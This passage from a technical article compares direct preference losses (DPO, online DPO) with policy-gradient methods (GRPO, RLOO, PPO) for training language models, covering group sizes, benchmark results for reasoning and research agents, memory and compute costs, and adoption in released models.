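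The choice of dataset changed DPO's average by more than this gap, from 54.7 to 61.0. Improving the reward model helped less than expected. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### Training on two responses

GRPO and online DPO probably performed similarly on mathematics tasks because, with right-or-wrong rewards, they push the policy in the same direction and differ only in how they weight each prompt. If k of the G responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO weights that prompt by √(k(G − k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this formula is exact even for small groups.

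With G = 2, a prompt contributes to GRPO's update only when one response is right and the other wrong. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate, and the weight is then ½. The average weight is therefore p(1 − p), the same as RLOO's. Online DPO on the same two responses has a weight of β/2 when the margin is zero, so its average is βp(1 − p). At zero margin, GRPO and online DPO therefore both follow the gradient of the success rate, up to a constant. They begin to differ as the margin grows, or when GRPO uses larger groups.

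*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, DPO and GRPO are built from the same contrasts between correct and incorrect responses. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form of GRPO that includes the clipped ratios. Lanchantin and colleagues added GRPO's loss to a version of DPO that used every correct-incorrect pair and found no substantial difference in reward, as one would expect if the two losses update the policy in the same directions.

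*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recounts the *It Takes Two* experiments, in which GRPO with two responses per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between good and bad responses, so it doesn't need the precise advantage estimates that a large group provides.

Small groups waste more prompts, however. The probability that all G responses are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

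| Success rate | No signal, G = 2 | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

An engineer who can generate 16 responses could generate them all for one prompt or two for each of eight prompts. At a success rate of 10%, the single large group has an 81% chance of containing both a success and a failure. The eight pairs contain an average of 1.4 such contrasts, each from a different prompt. This helps to explain how training with two responses per prompt can perform as well as training with larger groups, even though it wastes many prompts.

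A better plan is to vary the number of responses by problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a moderate problem that the model solves on its second attempt and a hard one it solves on its tenth. Eight responses are more than the moderate problem needs, but they give no signal on the hard one. Online DPO would benefit from the same adjustment because it also needs one success and one failure.

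*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that drawing more responses in iterative DPO for mathematics brought diminishing returns and raised the risk of rewarding solutions that the checker wrongly accepts. The paper's own method, PACE, matched or beat 16-sample iterative DPO with about a fifth of the computing power.

### Reasoning and agent tasks

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO and several offline losses. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO reached 58.0%, supervised fine-tuning 54.4%, IPO 52.2% and DPO 49.1%. But at 0.5 billion, DPO scored 34.0% and GRPO 32.5%. On MATH, a harder test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models from five of the methods scored within 0.6 points of one another.

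GRPO's advantage doesn't contradict the theoretical equivalence between the two losses, although Li suggests that it partly does. The equivalence concerns updates on the same responses, whereas GRPO trained on new responses and DPO on stored pairs. Some of the differences may also reflect formatting. Li's main measure requires the answer in an exact format, and under that rule the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7%, compared with 62.9% under a more flexible rule. Li did not run GRPO on models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO keeps its lead in larger models.

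Several other recent studies have the same confound. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains DPO on about 1,200 stored pairs and GRPO on a similar number of prompts, with the same training settings for every model size. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO trained on new responses with DPO and KTO trained on a fixed dataset. *HARGO* (2026) reports that DPO and SimPO underperform on high-performance computing tasks. These comparisons can help an engineer choose between complete training recipes, but they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

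Generating fresh responses is especially resource-intensive for research agents, which search the web and read pages before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent entirely offline. They fine-tuned it on 33,000 examples of successful research, then had it attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the two best and two worst formed four preference pairs. After filtering, about 21,000 pairs remained for DPO. The table compares the resulting agent with WebExplorer-8B, a similar-sized agent trained with online reinforcement learning.

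| Benchmark | OffSeeker, fine-tuned | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by 1 to 4 points, and each agent won on three benchmarks. Their fine-tuning data differed, so we can't tell from the table which update method is better. Zhou and colleagues also list scores for other agents before and after reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English BrowseComp and from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese one. The 9-billion-parameter DeepDive barely changed on either. Reinforcement learning therefore sometimes raises scores much more than offline DPO did here.

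The researchers ran GRPO for 50 steps to measure how much money and time online training takes. The run used about $350 of web searches and took 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. They put the search cost of offline training at zero, but creating the data also required web access. The 33,000 fine-tuning examples would have cost up to $370, at their price of $1 per thousand searches and their average of 11.2 tool calls per question. But other researchers can reuse offline data without paying again.

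### Memory, computing time and tuning

The table lists what each method needs during training.

| Method | Models | Responses to each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Policy, plus a reference policy or its stored log-probabilities | Two, from the dataset |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference policy and labeller | At least two generated, usually two used for training |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy and labeller, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | At least two generated, all used for training |
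| PPO | Policy, value network and labeller, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | One or more, all used for training |

PPO uses the most memory because it also trains a value network, which *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) describes as often equal in size to the policy. *HARGO* adds that these networks are unreliable for models with about 500 million parameters. GRPO and RLOO remove the value network, so DPO loses most of its memory advantage when compared with GRPO instead of PPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO also does not need the reference policy that online DPO keeps.

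Labelling responses with a reward model requires keeping that model in memory, whereas an answer checker needs no labelling model. Fast generation usually needs another copy of the policy on separate GPUs. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation.

DPO's remaining saving comes from training on fewer responses. If a system generates eight responses and DPO trains on two, its update processes a quarter as many as GRPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues note that this reduces memory use during training. The total time saved depends on how long generation takes. In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), a round of GRPO for coding agents spent 60 to 105 minutes on sampling and 30 to 75 on the update. If sampling took 80 minutes and the update took 50, cutting the update to a quarter would save about 38 of the 130 minutes, or 29%. The software environments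 in which the agents worked limited the speed of sampling in those runs, and DPO would need them too.

Offline DPO avoids that overhead but still takes longer than supervised fine-tuning. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 32.6 hours for a DPO run on a single H100, compared with 11.0 hours for a supervised run. A factor of about three is reasonable, because DPO processes two responses per example and also runs each through the reference policy.

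Online DPO can also reuse responses for longer. Lanchantin and colleagues successfully used it to train models in mathematics with responses up to 100 updates old. They didn't run the same test on GRPO because they considered its theory unclear for old responses. In earlier experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, online DPO tolerated old responses better than PPO. Newer policy-gradient methods can also use very old responses with an adjusted learning rate, so this advantage may be smaller than it was in 2024.

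None of the methods works well without tuning. DPO needs a suitable β and learning rate, and sometimes a larger epsilon. GRPO needs a group size and a decision about how to normalise rewards. PPO also needs a value network, advantage normalisation and a large batch. How much these choices matter depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, tuning raised PPO's score on introductory APPS problems by 26 points, more than its final 10-point lead over iterative DPO, but barely changed its dialogue reward.

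### Direct losses in released models

Lambert credits Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, with starting DPO's spread through popular models. Others that used DPO or a variant include Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B. Lambert considers policy-gradient methods slightly better overall, but the comparisons behind this view include the two PPO studies from 2024, so part of the gap may come from offline data. Lambert says developers kept using direct losses because they make it easy to test new data, which often matters more than the algorithm.

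The main stage of training shifted towards reinforcement learning with the arrival of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, was trained with GRPO at scale on tasks with checkable answers and on more open-ended ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a broader shift from PPO- or DPO-style preference training to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, long reasoning and tools. Lambert expects investment in reasoning models to improve the software for reinforcement learning, so that reinforcement learning keeps its lead in preference training too.

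Direct losses are still in use. Zhao and colleagues describe recent systems that combine supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning in successive stages. Among research agents, MiroThinker's developers released 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions trained with DPO. But of the eight other systems that Zhou and colleagues compare with OffSeeker, six combine offline training with online reinforcement learning, one uses only online training and one only offline. Their "offline" category includes supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how many of these systems used a direct preference loss.

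These accounts describe a move towards reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents. They don't show how many developers in 2026 still use a direct loss before or after that training, or whether those developers collect preference pairs once, in rounds or continuously.
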